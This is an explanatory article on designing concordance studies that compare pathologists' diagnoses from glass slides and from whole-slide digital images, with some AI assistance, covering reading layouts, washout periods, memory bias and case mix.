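# Diagnostic concordance studies before adopting digital slide reading and AI assistance: design, statistics and what they can miss

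## What changes when slides are read on a screen or with an algorithm

In a diagnostic concordance study, pathologists (the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue) diagnose the same samples in two ways, and investigators count how often the two diagnoses match. Laboratories mostly run such studies before they stop using microscopes. For more than a century, pathologists have read thin stained slices of tissue on glass slides. Many now read a *whole-slide image* instead, a high-resolution scan of an entire slide that the reader can move and magnify on a screen. A diagnosis from the slide under a microscope is a *glass reading*, and a diagnosis from the scan is a *digital reading*. If the pathologist also sees an algorithm's output, the diagnosis is an *assisted reading*.

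With digital slides, a laboratory can send an image to a specialist in another city, and a pathologist can read from home or pull up a patient's earlier biopsies. Algorithms also need a digital image to work on. The worry is that something the pathologist would have seen on the glass might not appear on the screen, and nobody would notice.

### One polyp, from tissue to report

After an endoscopist removes a small polyp from a patient's colon, laboratory staff fix it in formalin, embed it in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, mount them on glass and stain them. The pathologist reads the clinical details, looks over the slide at low power, moves to higher power where something seems odd, focuses up and down, and writes a report. The pathologist may have to decide whether the polyp is a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, or a sessile serrated lesion, which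 can develop into cancer and may lead to an earlier follow-up colonoscopy. The distinction depends largely on the shape of the glands at the polyp's base. If the slice misses the base, the pathologist can't see those glands with any microscope and may get the diagnosis wrong.

Digital reading adds new steps only after the slide is finished. The slide is prepared as before, so any folds or poor staining appear in the image. *Digital transformation of pathology*, a 2025 opinion paper from the European Society of Pathology, lists poor sections among the main reasons digital workflows fail to last.

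The scanner's software picks out the areas that seem to hold tissue, and the scanner photographs those in detail. If the software misses a tiny or very pale fragment, the screen shows only clean background where a pathologist could have spotted the fragment on the glass with the naked eye. The current validation guideline from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body that also accredits laboratories, is *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022). It describes missed tissue as rare but potentially devastating for the patient, and advises laboratories to confirm that everything on the glass is in the image.

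The reported rate of failed scans depends on who counts them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* (2024) cites a large centre where 1.19% of more than two million scans failed, mostly through machine errors such as skipped tissue, and gives 2.6% for its own department's early months. The rate looks much lower in *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* (2025), where pathologists sent back 29 of one month's 20,635 slides for rescanning and had 18 delivered as glass, ten of them because the scan was out of focus and three because tissue lay outside the scanned area. But this count includes only the faults that pathologists noticed, and a pathologist reading on screen can't report a missing tissue fragment without knowing it was on the slide.

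A scan of a tissue section normally records a single focal plane, so the reader can no longer adjust the focus. According to *Digital Pathology in Hematopathology* (2025), one plane can be enough for sections of wax-embedded tissue like the polyp, but not for smears of blood or bone marrow, where cells overlap at different depths. Scanners can record several planes, but this takes longer and produces larger files. Autofocus can leave blurred patches even in a flat section, and *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* (2025) describes software that flags patches as small as 32 micrometres across, a few cells wide. Readers also lose some optical techniques, such as polarised light, which makes certain crystals visible and was needed for three of the 18 slides re-examined on glass.

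The pathologist then views the image on a monitor. A single image can run to 10 gigapixels, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of digital pathology* (2021), so at any moment the monitor shows either the whole slide coarsely or a small part of it in fine detail. Colour, contrast and network speed all affect the reading. So does navigation, because the pathologist uses a mouse instead of sliding glass under a lens, and may skip an area or stay at too low a magnification. Some of this depends on how used to the screen the pathologist is. In the largest recent British comparison, *Variation within and between digital pathology and light microscopy* (2025), Snead, Azam and colleagues found that pathologists got faster on the screen as the study went on.

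*Digital Pathology*, a review article, reports the causes of disagreement between screen and glass diagnoses from a 2020 meta-analysis of 25 studies. Of the disagreements, 57% concerned how abnormal the cell nuclei looked or how to grade a lesion, 26% concerned otherwise difficult diagnoses, and 16% concerned small objects such as the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* or dividing cells. The image is a plausible cause of the disagreements over small objects. The grading disagreements are harder to attribute to the scanner, because pathologists also disagree about grading on glass.

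### What an algorithm can do to the reading

An algorithm adds advice, and what a study has to measure depends on the form the advice takes.

An algorithm can mark a suspicious area. For the polyp, it might outline a few glands near the base and leave the diagnosis to the pathologist. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) reports a trial in which pathologists in Utrecht used a tool of this kind on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The laboratory there cuts every block of node tissue at five levels, so one patient can have many slides, and a metastasis may be only a small cluster of cells. A correct mark spares the pathologist a search, but if the tool misses a metastasis, the pathologist may stop searching too early.

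An algorithm can also supply a grade or a count. In lung cancer, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that stain for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy, and the results are grouped using cutoffs at 1% and 50%. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (2025) shows samples that pathologists scored above 50% and two algorithms scored below it. A pathologist who sees an algorithm's score has to decide whether to change their own, and near a cutoff a small change puts the patient in a different treatment group.

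Some algorithms only sort the worklist so that likely cancers come up first. In theory this affects only how long patients wait, but it could also influence diagnoses, because a pathologist who knows how the list was sorted gets a hint about each case from its position.

Finally, an algorithm can clear slides that no person then reads. These slides have no new human diagnosis to pair with the old one, so the important measure is how many of them contained disease. Measuring this requires a person to read the cleared slides in the study.

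### The basic terms, on the same polyp

Suppose two pathologists, A and B, each read the polyp twice, on glass and on the screen, some weeks apart. (The case is invented.)

| Reader | Glass reading | Digital reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | hyperplastic polyp | sessile serrated lesion |
| B | sessile serrated lesion | sessile serrated lesion |

A's two readings differ in a way that would change the patient's follow-up, which makes the difference a *major discordance*. Snead and colleagues' rules for gut biopsies class this exact pair as clinically important. Any lesser difference is *minor*. If A had diagnosed "tubular adenoma" from the glass slide and "tubulovillous adenoma" on the screen, which are closely related growths, the same rules would have classed the difference as clinically unimportant.

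*Concordance* is the share of paired diagnoses that count as the same. A strict standard counts minor differences as disagreements, while a looser one counts only differences that affect the patient's management. In Snead and colleagues' study of 2,024 cases, all four pathologists gave glass and digital readings that agreed by the looser standard in 88.1% of cases and by the strict standard in 74.1%.

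*Intra-observer agreement* is agreement between one pathologist's own readings of the same slide. B's readings agree here, but A's do not. *Inter-observer agreement* is agreement between different pathologists, and A and B disagree even when both read the slide on glass. Comparing A's glass reading with B's digital reading would mix up the two kinds of agreement, because the mismatch could come from the screen or from the change of pathologist.

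The *reference diagnosis* is the one against which a study scores the readings, such as the original report or an expert consensus. Snead and colleagues used a consensus. If all eight readings of a case agreed, the shared diagnosis became the reference. If any differed in a clinically significant way, the pathologists who had read the case met, reviewed the images and reports, and decided together. Suppose they decide on a sessile serrated lesion. Then A was wrong on glass and right on the screen, so the major discordance was an improvement. Concordance alone can't show this because it measures only whether the diagnoses match, and the glass diagnosis may be the wrong one.

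### Why nobody should expect 100%

Even when pathologists read the same slides twice under a microscope, without a screen, their diagnoses won't all match. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed months before. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of benign samples with atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal without being cancer. Cells range continuously from slightly odd to plainly malignant, but the pathologist has to choose one category, so the same pathologist can classify a borderline case differently on different days.

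Numerical scores also vary between readings. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) describes a training course, using both microscopes and digital images, in which pathologists scored the same samples on two days. Across 4,441 repeated assessments, the two scores fell on opposite sides of the 1% cutoff in 4.1% and of the 50% cutoff in 8.6%. Different pathologists can disagree much more often. For 35 meningiomas, *The histopathological diagnosis of atypical meningioma* reports that four observers' rate of agreement on the "atypical" grade was 54% on glass and 60% on screen.

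Large comparisons of glass and screen contain the same background disagreement. Counts that Snead and colleagues published allow a simple calculation, which is not in their report. Four pathologists read each of 2,024 cases on glass, which makes 8,096 glass readings. In 164 cases one of the four differed from the consensus in a way that mattered to the patient, in 62 cases two did, in 27 three, and in 2 all four:

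164 + (62 × 2) + (27 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 377 readings, or 4.7%.

The same sum for the digital readings gives 167 + (64 × 2) + (25 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 390, or 4.8%. So pathologists disagreed with the consensus about as often with the microscope as on the screen. There were 170 + (55 × 2) + (14 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 326 such differences between each pathologist's own glass and digital readings, or 4.0%, which leaves a concordance of 96.0%. The study's headline figure of 99.95% is not the share of pairs that matched but an estimate from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases and between readers.

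A target of 100% concordance would therefore demand more agreement than pathologists achieve when they reread glass slides. If a pathologist repeats his or her own glass diagnosis 95% of the time, concordance between glass and screen would also be about 95% even if the screen had no effect. Evans and colleagues reason similarly. They advise laboratories to look for a cause when concordance falls below 95%, but they don't treat that figure as a pass mark. A perfect score is also somewhat suspect, because it could result from easy cases or from pathologists remembering their earlier diagnoses.

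### Who runs these studies, and what they decide

Concordance studies can look similar but inform different decisions. *Validation of Whole Slide Imaging in Pathology* (Pantanowitz, 2014) distinguishes between the purposes of vendor studies, clinical laboratory studies, and academic studies whose findings may not apply elsewhere.

Philips ran a study of 1,992 cases to get authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its system for a stated use. Pathologists re-read cases that already had a diagnosis, and the review *Digital Pathology* gives the rate of major discordance with that diagnosis as 4.9% on the screen and 4.6% on glass. The FDA considered whether the device, used as intended, did about as well as a microscope, and allowed it onto the market in 2017.

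The manufacturer's result can't show whether a laboratory's own pathologists can report from its own scanner, on slides from its own stainers. Evans and colleagues hold that every laboratory adopting the technology for diagnosis should carry out its own validation.

A national screening programme's decision on digital reading applies to many laboratories. In 2021, a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, found too little evidence to recommend digital reading in breast or cervical screening. Few studies had used screening samples, and most were small. Snead and colleagues' trial then provided data on breast and bowel screening samples. After a consultation with 31 respondents, four of whom had co-authored the trial, the committee endorsed digital reading as an optional alternative in breast, bowel and cervical screening (UK National Screening Committee, *Use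 of digital pathology in analysis of cancer screening samples*, 2023). The trial had focused on breast and bowel samples, so for cervical tissue the committee relied on experts who expected the findings to hold.

Even after national approval, *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes* (2025), the guidance for England, requires pathologists who will report screening cases to include screening specimens in their own validation. For cervical samples, the validation phase should cover three months of routine work.

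### What the CAP guideline covers

A laboratory doing its own study usually starts with the CAP guideline. Evans and colleagues define validation as showing, before any patient depends on a whole-slide imaging system, that it will perform as expected for its intended use and setting. Validation aims to ensure that pathologists diagnose at least as accurately as they do with a microscope, and to find and control any new risks from the technology. They explicitly exclude testing whether an individual pathologist is competent. The guideline's main recommendations are to use at least 60 cases, compare each pathologist's digital and microscope diagnoses of the same cases, and leave at least two weeks between the two readings.

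The guideline covers biopsies, surgical specimens, frozen sections (tissue frozen and read during an operation) and some blood and marrow pathology. It excludes cytology (the study of loose cells, as in a cervical smear), blood smears and marrow aspirates because the panel judged the evidence immature. It also excludes automated image analysis. Its recommendations are for pathologists who interpret images by eye, so they don't specify how many cases or what threshold a laboratory should use when adding an algorithm.

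The panel planned to review the guideline after four years. That date has passed, whether counted from online publication in May 2021 or print publication in April 2022. CAP still listed the 2021 update as current in late November 2026, and its August 2026 list of guidelines in preparation did not include a revision. The update is based on a literature search that ended in July 2020, five years before Snead and colleagues published their full results.

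## Choosing which readings to compare and keeping them independent

The meaning of a 98% concordance depends on which two diagnoses the investigators compared. Evans and colleagues want the same pathologist to read each case on glass and on screen. Other investigators score both readings against a reference diagnosis, compare a new digital reading with the report already in the patient's file, or ask pathologists to check their everyday cases on glass right after reading them on screen. These designs differ in cost and speed, and also in what they estimate.

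### Four layouts and what each one estimates

When the same pathologist reads each case with both methods, the study estimates how often the diagnosis changes between the two readings. Evans and colleagues prefer this design because it excludes disagreement between pathologists. The estimate still includes the pathologist's own inconsistency, and if the pathologist misses the same small tumour on glass and on screen, the two readings count as concordant.

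Ideally, both readings are of the same slide. Chen, Putra and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of A Nationwide Digital Pediatric Pathology Consultation Network*, compared glass and digital readings by 14 pathologists in nine Canadian hospitals, mostly of childhood cancers, and found that 257 of 269 pairs matched (95.5%). For 239 of those pairs, each hospital received its own set of glass slides, cut one after another from the same blocks of tissue, but everyone read scans of a single set, so the pathologists were comparing glass from one slice with a scan of a nearby slice. Such slices usually look alike, but a small feature in one can be missing from the next, so some of the 12 mismatches may have come from differences between the slices.

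Scoring both readings against a reference diagnosis gives an error rate for each, and the difference estimates how much accuracy pathologists gain or lose by switching. The large British trial by Snead and colleagues combined this with the same-reader comparison. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry lists three agreements for every sample: each pathologist's glass reading with their digital reading, the digital readings with the consensus, and the glass readings with the consensus. All three are worth keeping because equal error rates can hide many changed diagnoses. If a pathologist gets five of 100 cases wrong on glass and a different five wrong on screen, the error rate is 5% both ways, but concordance is only 90%. The laboratory would want to know whether the five digital errors have something in common.

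The simplest design needs only one new reading per case. Investigators take finished cases from the archive, have someone read the scans, and compare the result with the original report. Al-Janabi, Huisman and colleagues (2014), in *Whole slide images for primary diagnostics of urinary system pathology*, did this with 100 consecutive urinary tract cases in Utrecht. Two pathologists, who had the original clinical details but not the original diagnoses, agreed with the old report in 87% of cases. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining 13% came from reading scans and how much came from differences between pathologists or anything else that had changed since the first report.

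David Snead's group in Coventry used the same layout on a much larger scale in 2016, before their multicentre trial. Seventeen pathologists re-reported 3,017 cases (10,138 slides) from scans. The reader had written the original report in 1,009 cases, and a colleague had written it in the other 2,008. About two-thirds of the comparisons therefore measured agreement between different people as well as between glass and screen.

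The group did try to estimate how often diagnoses differ anyway, by counting the discrepancies that came up at multidisciplinary team meetings, where specialists discuss patients' results and treatment. This gave a baseline concordance of 98.78%. The digital results fell within the range expected from ordinary variation between readings. Liron Pantanowitz, discussing the study in the magazine The Pathologist, took this as proof that digital reading is no worse than reading glass slides.

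The weak part of the study is its baseline of 98.78% agreement, which comes from reviews for team meetings. Those reviewers usually know the original diagnosis and are checking it rather than diagnosing the case afresh, so they probably disagree less often. The baseline is therefore likely to be higher than the pathologists would have achieved by re-reading the glass slides without the original report. That would have made it harder for on-screen reading to match the baseline, so it doesn't undermine the favourable result, but the size of the screen's effect can't be accurately estimated from this study.

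In Leeds, Bethany Williams, Darren Treanor and their colleagues wanted pathologists to start reporting real cases on screen early, with the glass slides as a backup. In *Digital Pathology for the Primary Diagnosis of Breast Histopathological Specimens* (Williams, Hanby and Millican-Slater, 2018), three breast pathologists read their incoming cases on screen, wrote down a diagnosis, and then checked the glass before signing the report. Of 694 cases (about 15,000 slides), 1.2% showed a clinically significant difference. The group reviewed every disagreement together on both glass and screen, and at the end agreed with each pathologist which kinds of case still needed a check on glass. The UK's Royal College of Pathologists published the protocol as an example of best practice. *Department Wide Validation in Digital Pathology* (Kelleher, Colling and colleagues, 2023) describes how a teaching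 hospital in Oxford took twenty pathologists through a staged process based on the College's guidance.

This design estimates how often pathologists change a digital diagnosis when they look at the glass slide immediately afterward. It does not measure concordance between independent readings, because the pathologists already know their digital diagnosis when they read the glass.

In Leeds, the group settled seven of the eight significant disagreements in favour of the glass slides. On screen, pathologists had missed a small focus of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts), a few isolated tumour cells in a lymph node, and a deposit of weddellite, a calcium crystal that is hard to see. This result could reflect a weakness of screen reading or the order of the readings, because the pathologists always read the glass slides second, and a second look by any method will pick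 up some things that the first missed. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to read some of the cases on glass first.

In the eighth case, the pathologist found a small carcinoma in situ on the screen but then couldn't see it on the glass, and had to go back to the image to work out which slide it was on. With the glass alone, the pathologist might well have called the biopsy benign.

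Evidence is mixed on whether live checking gives higher concordance than separate readings, as one would expect when the pathologist's first opinion is still fresh. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a review article, reports that in experimental comparisons of breast biopsies from screening, glass and screen agreed in 216 of 225 cases (96%) at one department and 249 of 250 (99.6%) at another. Two live validations under the College's protocol fell between these, with agreement in 180 of 181 cases (99.4%) and 887 of 896 (99.0%).

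The Leeds group had a different aim from most investigators. In a doctoral thesis, Williams (2020) argues that pathologists learn more about the safe limits of digital reading from the discordant cases than from the concordance rate. If the aim is to teach each pathologist where he or she tends to go wrong, it hardly matters that the readings aren't independent. With live checking, no patient receives a report based on the screen alone. It is probably the best of the four layouts for a department that has already decided to go digital, but it's a weak way to test whether the screen is as good as the microscope.

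### Reading the glass twice

Pathologists don't always repeat their own glass diagnoses, so a laboratory needs to know how often its own pathologists do before it can interpret how well their glass and digital readings agree. Suppose the glass and digital readings match in 94% of cases. If the pathologists also repeat their glass diagnoses 94% of the time, there is no sign that reading on a screen has added disagreements. If they repeat them 99% of the time, reading on a screen has added about five disagreements per 100 cases.

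Williams and colleagues cite a systematic review of 38 studies in which glass and digital readings matched in 92.4% of cases on average. Ten of the studies also reported repeat readings on glass as a control, and those matched in 93.4%. The difference of one percentage point suggests that most of the disagreement between glass and digital readings would have occurred even if both readings had been on glass. The comparison is rough, however, because the ten studies may have used easier or harder cases than the rest.

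Even the large British trial lacked a direct control of this kind, because each pathologist read every case only once on glass. Snead and colleagues compared their result with 98.3%, a figure taken from *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology*, a meta-analysis of 25 earlier studies. That figure is also a concordance between glass and screen, so beating it means that the trial did at least as well as earlier comparisons of the same sort. It does not show how consistent the pathologists would have been using a microscope both times. The trial's comparison with the consensus is better evidence on this point, because the pathologists departed from the consensus about equally often with each method.

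The most direct control is to have every pathologist read each case twice on glass and once on screen. Evans and colleagues describe a variant used in studies that test whether digital reading is worse than glass by more than an agreed amount. The original report replaces one of the glass readings, and the investigators compare a new glass reading and a new digital reading with it. If the new glass readings differ from the original report in 4% of cases and the digital readings in 5%, only the extra 1 percentage point is attributed to digital reading. The 1,992-case trial that Philips ran for the FDA used this design.

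An extra reading takes time and gives the pathologist another chance to memorise the case. A laboratory can avoid both problems by having each pathologist read all the cases on glass, then re-read a random half on glass and the other half on the screen. Each pathologist then reads each case only twice, but each comparison is less precise because it uses half as many cases. Whichever design is used, the control has to involve the same pathologists, kind of cases, interval and definition of disagreement. Otherwise the baseline measures something else, as it did in Coventry.

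Investigators can also compare how well pathologists agree with each other on glass and on the screen. In *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis*, the two readers agreed about equally well on both, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.73 on glass and 0.72 on the screen. Many cases lacked a fresh glass reading by each reader, so the investigators used the original glass diagnosis instead. They warn that this may have inflated the agreement, since two readers can't disagree on a case when the same diagnosis is used for both.

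### Conduct of the readings

If everyone reads the glass slides first, the effect of the screen can't be separated from anything else that changes between the first and second readings. By the second reading, pathologists may remember the case, have had more practice, or have lost interest in the study. In the Canadian network, 11 of the 12 mismatches came from the part of the study in which pathologists read glass first. The digital diagnosis was closer to the original report in seven of the 12 and the glass diagnosis in four. Chen and colleagues cautiously interpreted this as a sign that the screen was no worse. But pathologists' memory of the first reading could have produced the same pattern, and so could chance, given how few cases there were.

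The remedy is to randomise which method comes first, as Snead and colleagues did. The order of cases should also change between readings, because a pathologist may remember what came before a biopsy, and may judge a borderline case more severely after a run of cancers. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, a review of studies in which readers see the same images repeatedly, recommends a different random order for each reader and each viewing. Evans and colleagues list random order as good practice but found no pathology study that had compared it with a fixed order. The argument for it is therefore theoretical, but randomising the order takes almost no effort.

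Pathologists know whether they are using a microscope or a screen, but investigators can blind them to nearly everything else. In the British trial, readers did not see the reference diagnosis, their colleagues' reports or their own first report, and investigators concealed any annotations other readers had made on the slides. The trial's management team controlled the interval between readings so that pathologists couldn't shorten it for convenience. A laboratory using old glass slides should also clean off ink dots, since a dot beside a suspicious gland points the reader to the diagnosis.

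Because readers know which method they are using, their attitude to it can affect what they write. One of the three Leeds pathologists gave confidence scores from 6 to 7 on glass but from 0 to 7 on the screen, although the averages were close (6.99 and 6.79). A pathologist who distrusts the screen may hedge more when using it, and one who knows that a glass check will soon follow may take less care.

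**Clinical information.** A pathologist who learns at the second reading that the patient has had cancer before may change the diagnosis for that reason alone. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of validation methods, therefore advises giving readers the same sections, stains and patient details each time. Evans and colleagues want the study to resemble real work, and they let laboratories include deeper cuts of the tissue, special stains and other test results. A study can follow both recommendations if these extras are available at both readings. Snead and colleagues excluded cases in which an earlier sample mattered to the interpretation. This kept the readings simple to compare but left out the review of old biopsies, where reading on screen might have an advantage.

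**Training.** If pathologists are still learning to use the software, their mistakes with it count as disagreements between glass and screen. The Leeds pathologists each had an hour of individual instruction and then read 20 deliberately difficult cases on both screen and glass. Their concordance averaged 92% (range 80% to 100%), and they discussed the errors before starting live work. Evans and colleagues say that trained pathologists must take part in a validation, but they found no evidence on what kind of training works or how much is enough, so they leave this to the laboratory's medical director.

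They also found no evidence that every pathologist in a department has to take part. Still, the choice of readers affects how well the result applies elsewhere. Of the 25 studies in the meta-analysis, 15 had fewer than five pathologists, and a small group of volunteers may well be keener on computers than their colleagues. The British trial is more convincing on this point because its 16 pathologists had between 3 and 35 years of experience, and most were new to digital reading.

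**Deferral to glass.** A pathologist reading on screen sometimes asks to see the glass slide before making a diagnosis. How investigators count these deferred cases can change the measured concordance more than the screen itself does. Suppose a pathologist reads 100 cases on screen, asks for the glass in ten, and matches his or her own glass diagnosis in 88 of the other 90. Excluding the ten deferred cases gives a concordance of 88 / 90 = 97.8%, while counting them all as failures of the screen gives 88%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader who sees only the first won't know that the pathologist deferred one case in ten.

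It helps if the pathologist writes down a provisional diagnosis before the glass slide arrives, so that the digital reading is preserved. One suggestion during consultation on the CAP guideline was to record how often pathologists defer to glass, for which cases and why, and whether everyone does it or only a few who dislike the screen. In Leeds, this kind of information led to working rules. Pathologists there now report from the screen as standard but go back to the glass for cancers whose grade could depend on the count of dividing cells, certain cellular breast tumours, cases where imaging showed calcium that they can't find on the screen, and difficult cases of a kind they didn't meet during validation.

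### How long to wait between the readings

A pathologist who recognises a slide may repeat the old diagnosis without looking carefully, and the two readings then agree for a reason unrelated to image quality. Investigators therefore leave a gap between readings, called the *washout period*, to let memory fade. The CAP guideline recommends at least two weeks.

Campbell, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design*, tested how well pathologists remember slides after a gap between readings. They showed three pathologists 120 slides. Two and four weeks later, the pathologists diagnosed a set of 120 slides, half repeats and half new, and said whether they remembered seeing each one. They recognised 40% of the repeats after two weeks and 31% after four.

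These are rough figures from three pathologists. Some of the hits may have been guesses, so it matters how often the pathologists also "remembered" slides they had never seen. Recognising a slide also isn't the same as remembering the diagnosis one gave it. Even so, a reading after two weeks would be hard to call independent if the reader recognises four cases in ten.

Memory can inflate concordance, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without memory, a pathologist's two glass readings would match in 95% of cases and the glass and digital readings in 90%, a difference of five percentage points. The worst assumption is that the pathologist repeats the old diagnosis for every case he or she recognises. If that is 40% of cases, glass-digital concordance rises to (0.40 × 100%) + (0.60 × 90%) = 94%. The same calculation gives 97% for the two glass readings, so the difference shrinks to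 three points.

| Cases recognised | Glass and glass | Glass and screen | Apparent cost of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 points |
| 31% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 3.5 points |
| 40% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 3.0 points |

Memory raises both concordances and makes the screen's effect look smaller. A glass-to-glass control only partly corrects for this, because it shows that agreement is high in general but still underestimates the loss from reading on screen. Randomising the reading order prevents memory from favouring one method over the other, but a remembered diagnosis still makes the two readings more alike, whichever comes first. The real distortion is probably milder than in the table, since pathologists who recognise a case don't always repeat their diagnosis.

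Evans and colleagues looked for signs of this in 14 published studies. Concordance averaged 93.2% in studies with gaps of two to eight weeks and 93.3% in studies with longer gaps, so they saw no reason to change the two-week minimum. This is weak support because the averages come from different studies, with different pathologists and cases, and concordance varies a lot between studies. Across the 33 studies that the panel used to estimate typical concordance, the middle half of the results ranged from 91.0% to 97.1%. That variation could easily hide a memory effect of one or two percentage points. In the invented example, reducing recognition from 40% to 31% lowers concordance by only 0.9 points. The panel also had no results from gaps under two weeks, so its review can't show that two weeks is better than two days.

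Evans, Lacchetti and colleagues (2021) report in the guideline's methods supplement, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, that panel members disagreed about how certain the evidence was and whether the benefits of a washout period outweighed its drawbacks. The panel still issued the recommendation as a strong one.

A longer gap is safer, though it delays the results. Snead and colleagues waited six weeks, and *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* suggests that seven should be adequate. For *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, eight readers each completed four sessions, with gaps averaging about six weeks, and the study took roughly a year. A laboratory that can't wait that long could at least use Campbell's method, which is to mix new cases in with the repeats, ask readers which ones they recognise, and check whether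 concordance is lower among the repeats they don't recognise. The recognised cases will tend to be the distinctive ones, so the two groups won't be perfectly comparable, but a large difference would suggest that memory may be inflating concordance.

Some people who commented on the draft CAP guideline wanted no gap between the two readings. They argued that a pathologist who views the slide and its scan side by side can see when the scanner has missed a piece of tissue, but can't do so after a two-week gap. They have a point, because comparing diagnoses may not reveal the fault. The diagnoses will probably differ if the missing piece contains a tumour, and an investigation may then find out why. But they will match if the piece is harmless, and the fault may go unnoticed even though it could hide a tumour in the next patient's scan.

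But someone other than the pathologist can make this check, so the pathologist's two readings can stay weeks apart. Evans and colleagues suggest that a scanning technologist compare every image in the validation set with its glass slide and report any missing tissue to the scanner's manufacturer. In Leeds, a technician checked which area the scanner had selected and where it had focused, and rescanned slides by hand when necessary.

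## Choosing the cases, and how many

Two laboratories with the same scanner and equally good pathologists can report concordances of 90% and 97% only because one chose harder cases. Pantanowitz lists case difficulty as an influence on measured concordance, along with study design, training and ordinary variation between observers. A laboratory therefore has to decide which cases to include before it decides how many.

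### How case mix sets the result

Overall concordance is a weighted average. Investigators can sort cases into groups, or *strata*, such as routine and difficult. They then multiply each stratum's concordance by its share of the cases and add up the results:

overall concordance = (share of stratum 1 × its concordance) + (share of stratum 2 × its concordance) + …

When Snead and colleagues planned their British trial, they assumed that glass and digital readings would agree in 98.8% of routine cases, 75% of moderately difficult ones and 55% of difficult ones. They took the routine figure from their earlier Coventry study, based the difficult figure on a range of 40% to 70% in the literature, and set the moderate figure about halfway between the two. These were planning guesses, but they show how much overall agreement depends on the mix of cases.

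| Routine / moderate / difficult | Calculation | Overall concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 69.2 + 15.0 + 5.5 | 89.7% |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 79.0 + 7.5 + 5.5 | 92.0% |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | 93.9 + 3.0 + 0.5 | 97.4% |

The investigators used the 70/20/10 mix to calculate their sample size, although they planned to recruit 80/10/10 in breast, gut and skin. The 95/4/1 mix is a hypothetical example of a mostly routine workload. The pathologists and the scanner are equally good in all three rows, but only the last row exceeds 95%.

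Overall concordance depends on both how hard the cases are and how well the pathologists read them, and the overall figure alone can't separate the two. If the investigators publish the concordance and number of cases for each stratum, another laboratory can weight the results by its own case mix to estimate the overall concordance it should expect.

### Consecutive, quota and enriched sets

The simplest way to choose cases is to take every one from a given date onward, as Al-Janabi and colleagues did with 100 urinary tract cases. The mix then resembles the laboratory's work, and nobody can leave out a case because it looks awkward. But most of the cases will be routine, and a rare diagnosis may not turn up.

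Calling cases "consecutive" also tells readers little unless they know where the cases came from. Jones, Nazarian and colleagues (2014), in *MGH Whole Slide Imaging Teleconsultation Practice in Dermatopathology*, took 52 consecutive skin cases and found major discrepancies between the glass and digital readings in two (3.8%). But a community hospital had sent all 52 to an academic centre for an expert opinion, so its pathologists had already picked out the cases they found hard. The result is useful to another consultation service, but a laboratory that mostly reports ordinary moles and cysts could reasonably expect fewer discrepancies.

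Investigators can instead set a quota for each type of specimen. *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis* included 88 cases, with four to seven from each of 16 combinations of specimen and preparation. A quota guarantees that pathologists test digital reading on every type of specimen the laboratory handles, and it can expose a preparation that scans badly. Three digital readings, all of sputum or lymph node samples, ended with the reader asking for the glass slide because the material was too thick. However, the overall concordance from a quota set does not reflect any laboratory's real workload. This study included almost as many joint fluid cases (four) as cervical samples (five).

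An *enriched* set deliberately includes a higher proportion of rare or difficult cases than routine work does. Dangott and Parwani (2010), in *Whole slide imaging for teleconsultation and clinical use*, discuss a study that selected difficult cases from many organs and found 91% concordance between glass and screen. Different pathologists read the glass and digital slides, with little clinical information, so the 9% disagreement can't all be attributed to the images. Enrichment makes the effect of the images even harder to isolate, because cases that are hard to read on a screen are often ones pathologists disagree about anyway.

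Snead and colleagues combined the approaches. For breast, gut and skin, they planned to take 80% of cases consecutively from laboratory archives, including at least 200 breast and 200 bowel screening cases, and to choose harder cases for the other 20%. Each specialty team agreed in advance what counted as moderately difficult or difficult. Moderately difficult cases were mostly large operation specimens, such as a mastectomy or a section of bowel removed for cancer. Difficult cases were mainly biopsies that pathologists tend to disagree about or that earlier studies had found troublesome on screen, including tiny lymph node metastases, low-grade carcinoma in situ of the breast, microorganisms, early cancers in polyps, and moles that resemble melanoma. The researchers counted every kidney biopsy as difficult. Because the definitions rest on specimen types and diagnoses, another laboratory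 can apply them to its own archive.

Exclusions also affect the mix of cases. The trial left out broken and oversized slides, tumours and related disorders of lymphoid tissue, repeat excisions in breast and skin, and cases sent from outside for a second opinion. For some large breast and gut specimens of more than ten blocks, pathologists could select representative slides. These choices are reasonable in a trial, but a laboratory that regularly uses oversized slides needs to test them itself.

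Past disagreements between glass and screen, such as those over grading and small objects reported in *Digital Pathology*, can guide which cases to enrich for. A laboratory that reports many stomach biopsies would benefit from including many with *Helicobacter pylori*.

Laboratories usually find such cases by searching the archive for a diagnosis, which someone made on glass. If a laboratory adds 30 small lymph node metastases this way, a pathologist has already seen every one of them under the microscope. The study can reveal metastases that readers miss on the screen, but it can't reveal any that pathologists missed under the microscope, because the archive lists those nodes as clear. Adding apparently clear nodes from similar patients makes the comparison fairer.

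### Weighting an enriched set back to the workload

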